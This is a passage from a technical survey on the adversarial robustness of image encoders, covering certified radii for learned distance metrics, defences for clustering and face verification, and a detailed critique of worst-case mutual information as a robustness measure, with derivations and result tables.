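Suppose an input $x$ is closer to an example $x^+$ of its own class than to an example $x^-$ of another. After a change $\delta$, the difference between the two distances is

$$d_M(x+\delta,x^-)-d_M(x+\delta,x^+)=d_M(x,x^-)-d_M(x,x^+)+2\,\delta^{\top}M(x^+-x^-).$$

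The terms with $\delta$ squared cancel, so the attacker's best move is a straight line. The shortest $\delta$ that brings the difference to zero has length

$$\tilde\epsilon=\frac{d_M(x,x^-)-d_M(x,x^+)}{2\,\|M(x^+-x^-)\|_2}.$$

With ordinary distance ($M$ equal to the identity), $x=(0,0)$, $x^+=(1,0)$ and $x^-=(3,0)$, the radius is $(9-1)/(2\times2)=2$. This matches the distance from $x$ to the boundary, which is halfway between the two examples, at $(2,0)$. Rescaling $M$ doesn't change this radius, so it can't grow just because the features get larger, as the margins in the prototype loss can.

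For $K=1$, the attack must bring $x$ at least as close to some wrong-class example as to every right-class example. For a given wrong-class example, this requires a change at least as large as the largest $\tilde\epsilon$ over right-class examples, so the guaranteed radius is the smallest of these values over all wrong-class examples. In general, with $k=(K+1)/2$, the guaranteed radius is the $k$-th smallest value over wrong-class examples of the $k$-th largest $\tilde\epsilon$ over right-class examples. No change to the test input with a smaller $\ell_2$ length can make a correct prediction wrong, provided the attacker has not altered the stored training examples.

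Wang and colleagues train $G$ to enlarge this radius and call the method ARML. They tested it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the USPS set of handwritten digits, and three other small or medium-sized datasets. For $K=1$, they could compute the exact smallest successful attack on each test input. The table gives the percentage of MNIST test images that the classifier gets wrong under some attack within the stated $\ell_2$ radius.

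| Metric | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.3 | 11.2 | 27.4 | 78.8 |
| NCA | 2.5 | 14.0 | 45.2 | 97.7 |
| LMNN | 3.2 | 64.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| ARML | 2.4 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 75.7 |

NCA and LMNN are older methods that learn a metric for accuracy on clean data. LMNN keeps classes apart by a large margin, yet at a radius of 1.0 almost every image can be successfully attacked, compared with about a quarter under plain Euclidean distance. Because these error rates are exact, LMNN's weakness does not depend on the choice of attack.

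ARML's advantage over plain Euclidean distance is modest, and on some datasets it nearly disappears. On USPS at a radius of 1.0, the error is 56.5% with ARML and 58.5% with Euclidean distance. ARML's main achievement is gaining the clean accuracy of a learned metric without the usual loss of robustness.

With $K=11$ the radius is only a lower bound. On MNIST at a radius of 1.0, 27.6% of images are either misclassified or uncertified by the proof, but only 7.7% are misclassified either before or after a black-box attack. The true error lies between these two figures.

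*Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) takes a similar approach, enlarging the sphere around each training example within which the example's nearest neighbour keeps the same label.

The guarantee does not cover deep encoders or their usual applications, and Wang and colleagues leave nonlinear metrics to future work. If the features came from a deep encoder with Lipschitz constant $L$, a guaranteed radius of $r$ in feature space would guarantee a radius of only $r/L$ in the image.

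### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Ke's defence for clustering trains an ensemble of encoders. It splits the training data into as many parts as there are encoders and trains each encoder on all but one part, leaving out a different part each time. The training attacks target the whole ensemble, so each encoder also learns from images that fool the others. On CUB with a small MobileNetV2 network, recall at 1 under ten-step PGD at 8/255 was 7.2% without a defence, 18.0% with adversarial training and 24.0% with the ensemble. Recall at 1 on unattacked images was about 53% for all three.

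The test was weak, because its attack left an undefended network at 7.2% and so probably missed many successful changes. At the same budget, Zhou and Patel reduced an undefended CUB network to 0.0% with the attack that pushes representations furthest. Panum and colleagues reduced theirs to 3.9% with less than a third of that budget, although the architectures differ. Ke also combines the encoders by majority vote, partly because a vote is not differentiable and so gives the attacker no gradient to follow. This risks gradient masking, and the paper reports no adaptive attack on the vote. However, each encoder alone was more robust than the competing defences in Ke's tests, so the vote cannot account for the whole gain.

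For retrieval with image-text encoders, *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* attacks the robust encoder's own representation, as an adaptive attacker would. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, queries altered with a perturbation size of 4/255 still retrieved related content. This result is based on inspecting examples, with no recall figure given.

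*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) reports that adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy by distorting the representation. Some developers therefore leave the encoder unchanged and put a separate module in front of it. FaceGuard, for example, detects and removes adversarial changes before verification. According to the survey, the effectiveness of such modules depends on how well they model the attacks they will meet, and they may overfit to particular ones.

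*StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder against a different kind of change, such as slight ageing, a new pose or different lighting. Its attack, BoundStyle, finds the code with which an image generator reproduces a person's photograph, then alters that code, within an $\ell_2$ limit, to make the resulting face as dissimilar as possible to another photograph of the same person. The limit applies to the code rather than the pixels, so the picture can change visibly while the person stays recognisable.

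The StyleAT defence combines three triplet losses. The first uses clean anchors, the second uses anchors altered by a three-step BoundStyle attack, and the third uses those altered anchors after two further steps of PGD. As in TLA, the negative is the nearest wrong match after the attack. Shapira and colleagues tested avoidance but not impersonation, because they considered avoidance harder to defend against. They ran white-box attacks on the defended encoder itself, so the test was adaptive in the important respect. They also tested against DiffPrivate, an attack based on a different kind of generator that was not used in training.

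On 216 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of face photographs, the defended ResNet accepted 84.3% of genuine pairs under BoundStyle with a budget of 2, against 70.8% for the original. With a budget of 3, the figures were 50.7% and 39.5%. Accuracy on unaltered images did not fall. On 156 pairs from a second set, VGG-Face, the gain was 5.8 points at a budget of 2 and 0.7 points, or one pair, at a budget of 3. People found the faces much harder to recognise at the largest budget, so some of those attacks may no longer count as adversarial examples.

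In the same experiments, the defence was much less effective when the attacker had access to the defended network. Under the strongest DiffPrivate attack on LFW, a defended RepVGG network accepted 88.9% of genuine pairs when the attacker had used the undefended network to make the images, but only 50.0% when the attacker had used the defended one. Without any defence, the network accepted 38.0%.

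*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports that its generated faces fooled a face encoder with certified robustness. Adversarially trained encoders withstood them better, though the attack succeeded against these encoders more often when it was transferred from another network. The first result may be consistent with the certificate, which covers only small changes to a given photograph, because a newly generated face may lie far outside that range.

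## What does worst-case mutual information say about the robustness a classifier can reach?

Many classifiers may share one encoder, so a single number that limits how robust any of them could be, computed from the encoder alone, would be useful. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) propose worst-case mutual information, which needs no labels. They prove that a low value caps the robust accuracy of every classifier built on the encoder, and the proof is sound apart from some misprints. However, a high value does not guarantee robustness, and an encoder that simply copies the image gets the highest value possible.

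### Moving every input by at most ε

Mutual information is a property of a whole distribution of inputs, so the attacker has to change the distribution and not just one image. Zhu and colleagues allow any new distribution within an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original. Wasserstein distances measure how far probability must travel to turn one distribution into another. The simplest version takes the average distance, so an attacker with an average budget of $\epsilon$ could leave 99% of the images alone and move the rest by $100\epsilon$. The ∞ version counts only the longest trip:

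$$W_\infty(\mu,\mu')=\inf_{\gamma}\;\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\Delta(x,x').$$

A plan $\gamma$ pairs inputs from the old distribution $\mu$ with inputs from the new one $\mu'$, and $\Delta$ is the distance between paired inputs. "Ess sup" means the largest distance in the plan, ignoring any set of pairs with zero probability. The ball therefore contains the distributions that the attacker can produce by moving every input by at most $\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the usual perturbation budget, and $\Delta$ can come from the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ or any other norm.

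Let $X$ be the original input and $X'$ the moved one. The worst-case mutual information of an encoder $g$ is

$$I_\epsilon(g)=\inf_{W_\infty(\mu_{X'},\,\mu_X)\le\epsilon} I(X';g(X')),$$

and its representation vulnerability is the amount of information that the attacker can remove:

$$\mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g)=I(X;g(X))-I_\epsilon(g).$$

The vulnerability is never negative, because the attacker may leave every input where it is. Multiplying all the features by ten changes neither quantity.

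If the inputs are discrete and the encoder uses no randomness, the input fully determines the output. The uncertainty $H(g(X')\mid X')$ is then zero, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the output, $H(g(X'))$. The attacker therefore tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

Suppose an input is equally likely to be 0, 1, 20 or 21, and the attacker may add or subtract 1. The table gives the information in nats for four encoders.

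| What the encoder outputs | Ordinary information | Worst-case information | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number itself | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Whether it is above 10 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Whether it is odd | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Always the same value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker can turn every 1 into a 0 and every 21 into a 20. That leaves two equally likely numbers, 0 and 20, instead of four, and both are even. No allowed change moves a number across 10, so an encoder that reports only whether the number is above or below 10 loses no information and has zero vulnerability. A constant encoder, which is a case of collapse, also has zero vulnerability, so low vulnerability alone does little to show that an encoder is useful.

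### Two earlier definitions of robust features

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, look at how far an attack changes a feature's value. They call a function $f$ $(\epsilon,\delta,\gamma)$-robust if

$$\Pr_x\big[\exists\,x':\;\Delta(x,x')\le\epsilon\ \text{and}\ |f(x)-f(x')|\ge\delta\big]\le\gamma .$$

Garg and colleagues also require the feature to vary by a fixed amount across the dataset, which rules out both constant and shrunken features. Zhu and colleagues' objection that anyone can pass this test by dividing $f$ by a large constant therefore applies only to the formula without this requirement. Garg and colleagues build their features by linking data points that lie close together and giving linked points similar values. With links between numbers up to 6 apart, this method gives 0 and 1 the value ½ and gives 20 and 21 the value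 −½ (or the same values with the signs reversed), so it finds the encoder that outputs which side of 10 a number is on.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define robustness relative to a task. With labels $y=\pm1$ and a feature scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when the attacker picks the worst change for each labelled input:

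$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

If the task is to tell odd numbers from even ones, a feature equal to 1 for odd numbers and −1 for even ones has a usefulness of 1. The attacker can reduce the correlation to −1 by flipping the feature on every input, but this leaves the information intact, as with the inverted coin feature. To remove the information, the attacker would instead make every number even.

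The definition by Ilyas and colleagues supports their view that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adopts the same definitions but argues that the theory leaves out "adversarial bugs", attacks that exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that vulnerability can have other causes. Worst-case mutual information doesn't require distinguishing between these causes, because it depends only on how the encoder's output responds to the attack.

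### A cap on robust accuracy

Zhu and colleagues' main theorem assumes $K$ equally likely classes. For every downstream classifier $h$, it gives

$$\text{robust accuracy of } h\circ g\;\le\;\frac{I_\epsilon(g)+\log 2}{\log K}.$$

Robust accuracy here is the ideal figure, against every allowed change, and one minus it is the adversarial risk. The proof has three steps.

The first step is to rewrite adversarial risk as the error under the worst allowed shift of the distribution. Consider the shift that moves every input the attacker can make the classifier get wrong to a point where the classifier fails, and leaves the other inputs alone. This shift is allowed because it moves no input by more than $\epsilon$, and its error rate equals the adversarial risk. No allowed shift has a higher error rate, since moves of at most $\epsilon$ can produce errors only on those same vulnerable inputs.

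The second step limits what the prediction can reveal about the label. For any one shift, let $Y$ be the label and $\hat Y=h(g(X'))$ the prediction. They form a chain:

$$Y\to X'\to g(X')\to\hat Y .$$

Each variable in the chain depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The data-processing inequality says that no step in such a chain can create information about an earlier variable. Applying it twice gives

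$$I(Y;\hat Y)\le I(X';\hat Y)\le I(X';g(X')).$$

The attacker may use the label when choosing where to move an input. The chain still holds because the encoder receives only $X'$.

The third step turns limited information into a minimum error rate through Fano's inequality. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe it as the oldest tool of its kind and arguably still the most versatile. Before the prediction, the uncertainty about the label is $\log K$. After it, $\log K-I(Y;\hat Y)$ remains. Someone could remove the rest by saying whether the prediction was right, which takes at most $\log 2$ of information, and then naming the true label if it was wrong. Naming a label takes at most $\log K$ and happens with probability $P_e$, the error rate. So

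$$\log K-I(Y;\hat Y)\le\log 2+P_e\log K,$$

which rearranges to

$$P_e\ge1-\frac{I(Y;\hat Y)+\log 2}{\log K}.$$

The bound still holds for every shift if we replace $I(Y;\hat Y)$ with the larger $I(X';g(X'))$. It is strongest for the shift where $I(X';g(X'))$ is smallest, and the first step turns that strongest bound into a bound on adversarial risk. This result holds regardless of how $h$ was trained.

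In the appendix, the lemma that states Fano's inequality has a minus sign before $\log 2$, which would put the error rate above 100% when the mutual information is zero. The proof uses the correct plus sign, so the theorem isn't affected.

### How strict the cap is

With ten classes, $\log K$ is 2.303 nats. An encoder with no worst-case information can still have a cap of $0.693/2.303=30.1\%$, although random guessing scores only 10%. The difference comes from allowing a full $\log 2$ for saying whether the prediction was right. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) uses the binary entropy function, which gives the exact uncertainty of a yes-or-no question:

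$$H_2(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Using it in the same argument, and noting that only $K-1$ labels remain after a wrong prediction, gives the sharper condition

$$H_2(P_e)+P_e\log(K-1)\ge\log K-I_\epsilon(g)$$

for error rates up to $1-1/K$. The table compares the two caps for ten classes.

| Worst-case information (nats) | Cap from the theorem | Cap from the sharper form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | 10.0% |
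| 0.50 | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| 1.08 | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| 1.61 | 100% | 86.5% |

The highest worst-case mutual information that Zhu and colleagues estimated for the class scores of any adversarially trained network they tested was 1.08 nats, for a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10. This caps robust accuracy at 77.0%, which they consider unsatisfactory for such an easy dataset. Zhu's later summary of the work gives a cap of about 75% for a ResNet-18.

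Once worst-case mutual information reaches 1.61 nats ($\log 5$), the theorem no longer rules out any level of robust accuracy. The sharper form still limits accuracy up to 2.30 nats, the entropy of the label. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the information a network must keep to reach a given accuracy. If the 73.71% of the best network on RobustBench were its true robust accuracy, every layer of that network would have to keep at least 1.00 nats in the worst case.

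The theorem's cap also depends on the number of classes. With 100 classes, the cap is 15.1% when worst-case mutual information is zero and reaches 100% at 3.91 nats, beyond which it imposes no limit. With two classes, it imposes no limit at any level of mutual information, since $\log 2/\log 2$ is already 100%.

### The two-class Gaussian theorem

Zhu and colleagues prove a separate theorem for a simple problem with two classes. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs of class +1 follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\theta^*$, and inputs of class −1 follow one with mean $-\theta^*$ and the same covariance $\Sigma^*$. The encoder outputs a single sign,

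$$g(x)=\mathrm{sgn}(w^{\top}x),\qquad \|w\|_2=1 .$$

Only the position of $x$ along the direction $w$ matters. Let $m=|w^{\top}\theta^*|$ be the projected class mean, $\sigma=\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma^*w}$ the standard deviation along $w$, and $e$ the largest change the attacker can make to $w^{\top}x$. The value of $e$ is $\epsilon$ for an $\ell_2$ budget and $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w$ for an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

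The theorem concerns the adversarial gap, which is the adversarial risk minus the ordinary error rate. The best classifier that uses the sign without ignoring it makes an error when an input falls on the wrong side of zero, and the attacker can push every input towards that side by $e$. If $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, the gap is

$$\mathrm{AG}=\Pr\Big[\frac{m-e}{\sigma}\le Z\le\frac{m}{\sigma}\Big].$$

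The vulnerability comes from a different attack. Without one, the output is +1 half the time, so its entropy is $\log 2$. To lower the entropy, the attacker pushes all the inputs in the same direction, which makes one sign more common. Its share rises from ½ to $\tfrac12+s$, where

$$s=\frac12\Pr\Big[\frac{m-e}{\sigma}\le Z\le\frac{m+e}{\sigma}\Big],\qquad \mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g)=\log 2-H_2\big(\tfrac12-s\big).$$

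The interval in the formula for $s$ is twice as wide as the one for the gap. The bell curve is lower further from zero, so the extra half contains at most as much probability as the half they share. Hence $s$ lies between $\tfrac12\mathrm{AG}$ and $\mathrm{AG}$, and

$$\log 2-H_2\big(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\mathrm{AG}\big)\;\le\;\mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g)\;\le\;\log 2-H_2\big(\tfrac12-\mathrm{AG}\big).$$

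If the gap exceeds ½, the upper limit is simply $\log 2$.

With a projected mean of 1, a standard deviation of 1 and a projected budget of 0.5, clean accuracy is 84.1% and robust accuracy is 69.1%, a gap of 0.150. The imbalance $s$ is 0.121, which gives a vulnerability of 0.0295 nats, within the theorem's limits of 0.0113 and 0.0456. From the vulnerability alone, one could conclude that the gap lies between 0.121 and 0.242.

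The preprint and the conference version by Zhu and colleagues both print these two limits in the opposite order. In the example, the vulnerability would have to be at least 0.0456 and at most 0.0113. The mistake probably began in the appendix, which correctly calculates $s$ with the factor ½ but drops the factor from the next formula. The corrected theorem still supports Zhu and colleagues' reading that a low vulnerability implies a small gap and a high vulnerability implies a gap of some size.

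### The attack that removes information and the attack that causes errors

The two attacks also behave differently in the Gaussian example. The attack on information might push every input down by 0.5. This lowers accuracy on class +1 to 69.1%, but raises it to 93.3% on class −1, whose inputs move further onto the correct side of the decision boundary. Overall accuracy is 81.2%, only 3 percentage points below the clean figure.

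The attack on accuracy pushes each class towards the other. Accuracy on each class is then 69.1%, but the output is still +1 half the time, so its entropy is still $\log 2$. The shift that lowers accuracy the most therefore removes no mutual information between input and representation. The theorem can connect the two quantities only because both depend on how many inputs lie near the boundary.

The vulnerability also doesn't measure whether a feature is relevant to the label. Suppose the input has a second coordinate with a mean of 0 in both classes and a standard deviation of 10. An encoder that outputs the sign of this coordinate has a vulnerability of only 0.0008 nats at the same budget of 0.5, because the coordinate is rarely close enough to zero for the attacker to change its sign. Its worst-case information is 0.692 nats, compared with 0.664 for the useful direction. Training an encoder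 to maximise worst-case information would therefore select the coordinate that is unrelated to the label, and clean accuracy would be 50%.

### Why a high value guarantees nothing

The general theorem says that robust classification needs a certain amount of worst-case information. The following derivations show why having that amount isn't enough.

No measure that ignores labels, including worst-case mutual information, can distinguish a task that a classifier can solve robustly from one that it cannot. In the earlier example, the inputs are 0, 1, 20 and 21, and the attacker can change each by at most 1. A classifier on the raw number can correctly determine whether the original input was above 10 under every attack. But no classifier can exceed 50% robust accuracy at determining whether the input was odd, because the attacker can move both 0 and 1 to the same number, and can do the same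 with 20 and 21. Every encoder has the same worst-case mutual information in both tasks because the inputs are the same.

The proof loses this distinction in its second step, which replaces information about the label with information about the whole input. In the odd-or-even task, moving 1 to 0 and 21 to 20 reduces the information about the label to zero. The raw number still carries 0.693 nats of information about the input, but only about whether it is above or below 10. A bound that used information about the label would reveal the problem, but computing it would require labels.

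The same step allows a more general counterexample. For discrete inputs and any encoder without randomness,

$$I(X';g(X'))=H(g(X'))\le H(X').$$

The inequality holds because a function of $X'$ can't be more uncertain than $X'$ itself. The identity map, which outputs the input unchanged, has mutual information $I(X';X')=H(X')$, so it carries at least as much information as any other encoder under every shift. It therefore maximises worst-case mutual information.

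On CIFAR-10, this maximum is far above the values for which the theorem gives a cap. The 10,000 test images, each equally likely, have an entropy of $\log 10{,}000=9.2$ nats. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make two of them identical only if no pixel value differs by more than 16/255, which is rare for different photographs. The identity map therefore keeps roughly 9 nats under attack, almost six times the 1.61 nats at which the cap disappears.

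But an encoder that copies its input adds no robustness. If $h$ is an undefended network, the robust accuracy of the whole system can be 0.0%, as it is for the undefended network on RobustBench. If $h$ is the best network on that leaderboard, it is about 73%. The encoder and its worst-case information are the same in both systems, so the difference comes entirely from $h$.

Penalising vulnerability doesn't necessarily help. Zhu and colleagues' training objective subtracts $\beta$ times the vulnerability from the ordinary information, which is the same as

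$$(1-\beta)\,I(X;g(X))+\beta\,I_\epsilon(g).$$

The identity map maximises both terms, so it is optimal for every $\beta$ from 0 to 1, including the value of 1 that they use. A $\beta$ above 1 puts a negative weight on ordinary information, so the identity map may no longer be optimal. In the example with four numbers, copying the number and reporting only which side of 10 it is on tie at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=2$, copying scores $1.386-2\times0.693=0$, while reporting the side scores 0.693.

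### Continuous inputs

The definitions have another problem when inputs are continuous, because the mutual information can be infinite. For example, an encoder might output the brightness of a single pixel, which varies continuously between 0 and 1. If we divide the possible outputs into $n$ equally likely intervals, the output determines which interval the brightness lies in, so the mutual information is at least $\log n$. This holds for every $n$, so the mutual information is infinite. The same argument works for any deterministic encoder whose output has a continuous distribution.

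The attacker can make this information finite by rounding each pixel value to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels, which an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows. The single-pixel encoder then carries at most $\log 16=2.77$ nats. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so no deterministic encoder can carry more than $3072\log 16\approx8{,}500$ nats after rounding. Such an encoder's worst-case information is therefore finite, but its ordinary information is infinite. Representation vulnerability, the difference between the two, is then infinite for both robust and fragile encoders.

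The information is finite for stored photographs because each pixel value is one of 256 whole numbers. Rounding the output or adding random noise to it would also make the information finite. The measured vulnerability would then depend on how coarse the rounding was or how much noise was added, and the definition doesn't specify either.

### What a narrow encoder and a limited estimator must add

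In practice, maximising worst-case information leads to robust features only if the encoder can't simply copy its input. A narrow encoder may prevent this. In the example with four numbers, an encoder limited to two output values can't copy its input. Reporting which side of 10 the number is on then gives the most worst-case information, and reporting whether it is odd gives none. The encoder can keep only some distinctions, and those that an attack can easily change add little to worst-case information.

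The useless Gaussian coordinate shows that the distinctions that survive an attack may not concern the label. Narrowness helps a classifier only if the distinctions hardest to attack also separate the classes. That may well be true of photographs of animals and vehicles, where shape survives small changes better than fine texture does, but the theorem does not prove it.

Zhu and colleagues' encoder reduces each CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 pixel values to 64 numbers. At the usual 32 bits each, 64 numbers can still store 2,048 bits, or about 1,420 nats, which is easily enough to give every image in the dataset its own code. A network of ordinary size may be unable to learn such a code, because the code might assign very different numbers to similar pictures. The theory doesn't include this limit of the network and its training.

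The other possible explanation is the estimator. Computing mutual information exactly requires knowing the distribution of images, so Zhu and colleagues estimate it with a second neural network. This network detects only the relationships between image and representation that it can learn. An encoder trained to raise the estimate must therefore encode information in a form that another network can use, which is probably also easier for a classifier to use.

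The estimates are small enough to suggest that this limit matters a great deal. If an encoder gives each of the 10,000 test images a different vector, its ordinary mutual information over those images is 9.2 nats. Zhu and colleagues estimate at most 1.75 nats for their networks' class scores. Unless most of the images share exactly the same scores, the estimator misses most of the mutual information as formally defined.

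That also makes the cap of 77.0% less certain. The theorem requires the true worst-case information, and an estimate that is too low gives a cap that is too low. The estimate can also be too high if the attack fails to find the worst shift. The estimate of 1.08 nats therefore doesn't prove that every classifier built on that DenseNet's scores must stay below 77.0%.

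## How is worst-case mutual information maximised, and how robust are the resulting features?

In theory, an encoder can maximise worst-case mutual information by copying its input, so only experiments can show whether the objective produces robust features. Zhu and colleagues used this objective to train a small encoder on CIFAR-10 without labels. A classifier built on its features had twice the robust accuracy of one built on features from ordinary information maximisation, but was still well below a network trained adversarially with labels.

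### Estimating mutual information with a network

To estimate mutual information from samples, Zhu and colleagues use the mutual information neural estimator, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in *MINE* (2018). It trains a network $T_\theta$ to score pairs, each made up of an image $x$ and a representation $z$. In a matched pair, $z$ comes from $x$. In a mismatched pair, it comes from another image. The estimate is

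$$\hat I(X;Z)=\sup_\theta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[T_\theta(x,z)\big]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{T_\theta(x,z)}\big]\Big),$$

where "sup" is the highest value that any weights $\theta$ can reach.

Suppose half the pictures show horses and half show deer, and $z$ is always the correct label. Suppose also that the network scores a pair 2 if the picture and $z$ agree and 0 if they don't. All the matched pairs agree, so the first term is 2. Half of the mismatched pairs agree by chance, so the second term is $\log\tfrac12(e^2+1)=1.43$, and the estimate is 0.57 nats. Raising the score for agreement from 2 to 5 gives 0.686 nats, and the estimate approaches the true value, $\log 2=0.693$, as the score rises further. With unlimited data, no scoring rule can give an estimate above the true value, so MINE gives a lower bound.

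The scoring network has two branches, one for the image and one for the representation. Each produces a vector, and the score is the dot product of the two. This design, the encoder and the main baseline all come from Hjelm and colleagues' *Learning Deep Representations by Mutual Information Estimation and Maximization* (2018). Hjelm and colleagues let the encoder and the estimator share some weights, whereas Zhu and colleagues keep them separate.

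### The training loop

Instead of searching every distribution within the perturbation budget, Zhu and colleagues search only those they can reach by moving each sampled image by at most $\epsilon$. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of $B$ unlabelled images. For each image $i$, draw $N$ images at random from the batch, whose representations will form mismatched pairs with it.
2. With the encoder $g$ and the estimator fixed, run PGD on all the images together to lower the estimate
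$$J=\underset{i}{\mathrm{mean}}\;T_\theta(x_i',z_i')\;-\;\log\,\underset{i,\;k\in M_i}{\mathrm{mean}}\;e^{T_\theta(x_i',z_k')},$$
where $x_i'$ is the moved version of image $i$, $z_i'=g(x_i')$ is its representation, and $M_i$ is the set of $N$ images drawn for it in step 1.
3. With the moved images fixed, update the weights of both the estimator and the encoder to raise $J$.

The second term of $J$ combines each image with the representations of other images, so the best perturbation of one image depends on how the others have been perturbed, unlike in ordinary adversarial training.

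The search adds $B\cdot S$ single-image forward and backward passes to each training step, where $B$ is the batch size and $S$ is the number of PGD steps. For CIFAR-10, with 128 images per batch and seven PGD steps, that is 896 passes on top of the 128 for the update, so each training step takes roughly eight times as much compute as in ordinary information maximisation.

The same procedure can measure the worst-case information of an already trained network. The encoder stays fixed, and only the estimator trains against the attack. PGD then attacks a set of test images using the best estimator found, and the average of $J$ over batches of those images is the estimate.

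### Results on CIFAR-10

The encoder is a small convolutional network that reduces each image to 64 numbers. After training it without labels, Zhu and colleagues used labelled images to train a classifier on top, either a two-layer network or a single linear layer. They trained each kind of classifier separately on clean images and on attacked ones. The test attack was PGD at 8/255, with seven steps of size 0.01. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over four runs.

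| Encoder | Classifier training | Two-layer, clean | Two-layer, attacked | Linear, clean | Linear, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information | Clean images | 58.8 | 0.2 | 47.0 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary information | Attacked images | 29.8 | 15.1 | 22.8 | 10.3 |
| Worst-case information | Clean images | 62.5 | 14.1 | 50.3 | 11.0 |
| Worst-case information | Clean images, stopped early | 51.6 | 27.5 | 48.6 | 13.5 |
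| Worst-case information | Attacked images | 52.3 | 31.5 | 43.6 | 25.2 |
| Supervised | Clean images | 86.3 | 0.1 | 86.4 | 0.0 |
| Supervised | Attacked images | 70.7 | 40.5 | 72.4 | 40.0 |

In the supervised rows, the encoder and classifier were trained together using labels. The standard deviation over the four runs was 3.3 points for the clean accuracy of the two-layer classifier with early stopping, and at most 1.5 points for all other results.

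The fairest comparison is between the two unsupervised encoders when both classifiers are trained on attacked images, because the difference in accuracy then comes from the encoders. Worst-case training raised robust accuracy from 15.1% to 31.5% and clean accuracy from 29.8% to 52.3%.

The early-stopping row shows that the robustness is fragile. For this row, Zhu and colleagues trained the classifier on clean images but stopped when its robust accuracy was highest. Further training raised clean accuracy from 51.6% to 62.5% and cut robust accuracy from 27.5% to 14.1%. The 64 features probably still contain details that help with clean images but are easy to attack, and the classifier gradually learns to rely on them. The objective does not train the encoder to discard such details. The 27.5% may also be slightly too high, because Zhu and colleagues do not say which images they used to decide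 when to stop.

With the two-layer classifier, the unsupervised encoder's robust accuracy is 9 points lower than the fully supervised network's, and its clean accuracy is 18 points lower. But under attack, both keep a similar share of their clean accuracy, 60% for the unsupervised encoder and 57% for the supervised network. Most of the gap on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from features that distinguish the classes less well even without an attack. The paper has no experiment with fewer labels, although labels are scarce in many of the settings where an unsupervised encoder would be most useful.

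These figures come from PGD alone, and AutoAttack would probably lower them. The PGD attack is less limited than the one in Mustafa and colleagues' first tests, since seven steps of 0.01 can move a pixel value across the whole allowed range. The 14.1% is the least certain figure, because training a classifier on clean images can inflate its class scores until a cross-entropy attack has almost no gradient left. If the classifier also trained on attacked images, its accuracy is less likely to collapse under AutoAttack. TLA, which used attacked images throughout, lost only 2.6 points.

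### MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table covers two-layer classifiers trained on attacked images. Each entry gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then under ten-step PGD.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary information | Worst-case information | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
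| MNIST, 0.3 | 45.0 / 16.7 | 95.1 / 60.6 | 99.3 / 95.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 48.6 / 15.0 | 84.3 / 70.4 | 87.9 / 77.6 |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 19.6 / 19.6 | 68.3 / 40.2 | 90.1 / 65.4 |

Worst-case training again beats ordinary information maximisation by a wide margin. It comes within about 7 points of supervised robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, but trails by 25 points on SVHN and 35 on MNIST. The gap on MNIST is this large even though MNIST is usually the easiest of these datasets and the unsupervised features are nearly as good as the supervised ones on clean digits. A supervised network of the same kind reached 95.7% accuracy under attack, so the network can represent robust features of digits, but maximising the estimate did not produce them.

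On SVHN, the baseline's clean and robust accuracies are both 19.59% in every run. The same happens with linear classifiers on Fashion-MNIST (10.00%) and MNIST (11.35%). A classifier that gives every image the same label would produce this pattern, because no attack can change its answer. The figures are consistent with this, since 19.59% of the SVHN test images and 11.35% of the MNIST test images show a 1, and each Fashion-MNIST class makes up 10% of its test set. These classifiers learned nothing useful, so their scores don't measure how robust a classifier on the ordinary features could be. Those features may not allow a robust classifier, or training may have got stuck.

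Worst-case training sometimes improved accuracy on clean images too. When the classifiers were trained on clean images, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 62.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.2% to 74.3% on SVHN, but fell slightly on MNIST. Zhu and colleagues suggest that information which survives an attack also generalises better to new images. The attacked images may also have acted as extra training data.

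### Vulnerability in networks that were already trained

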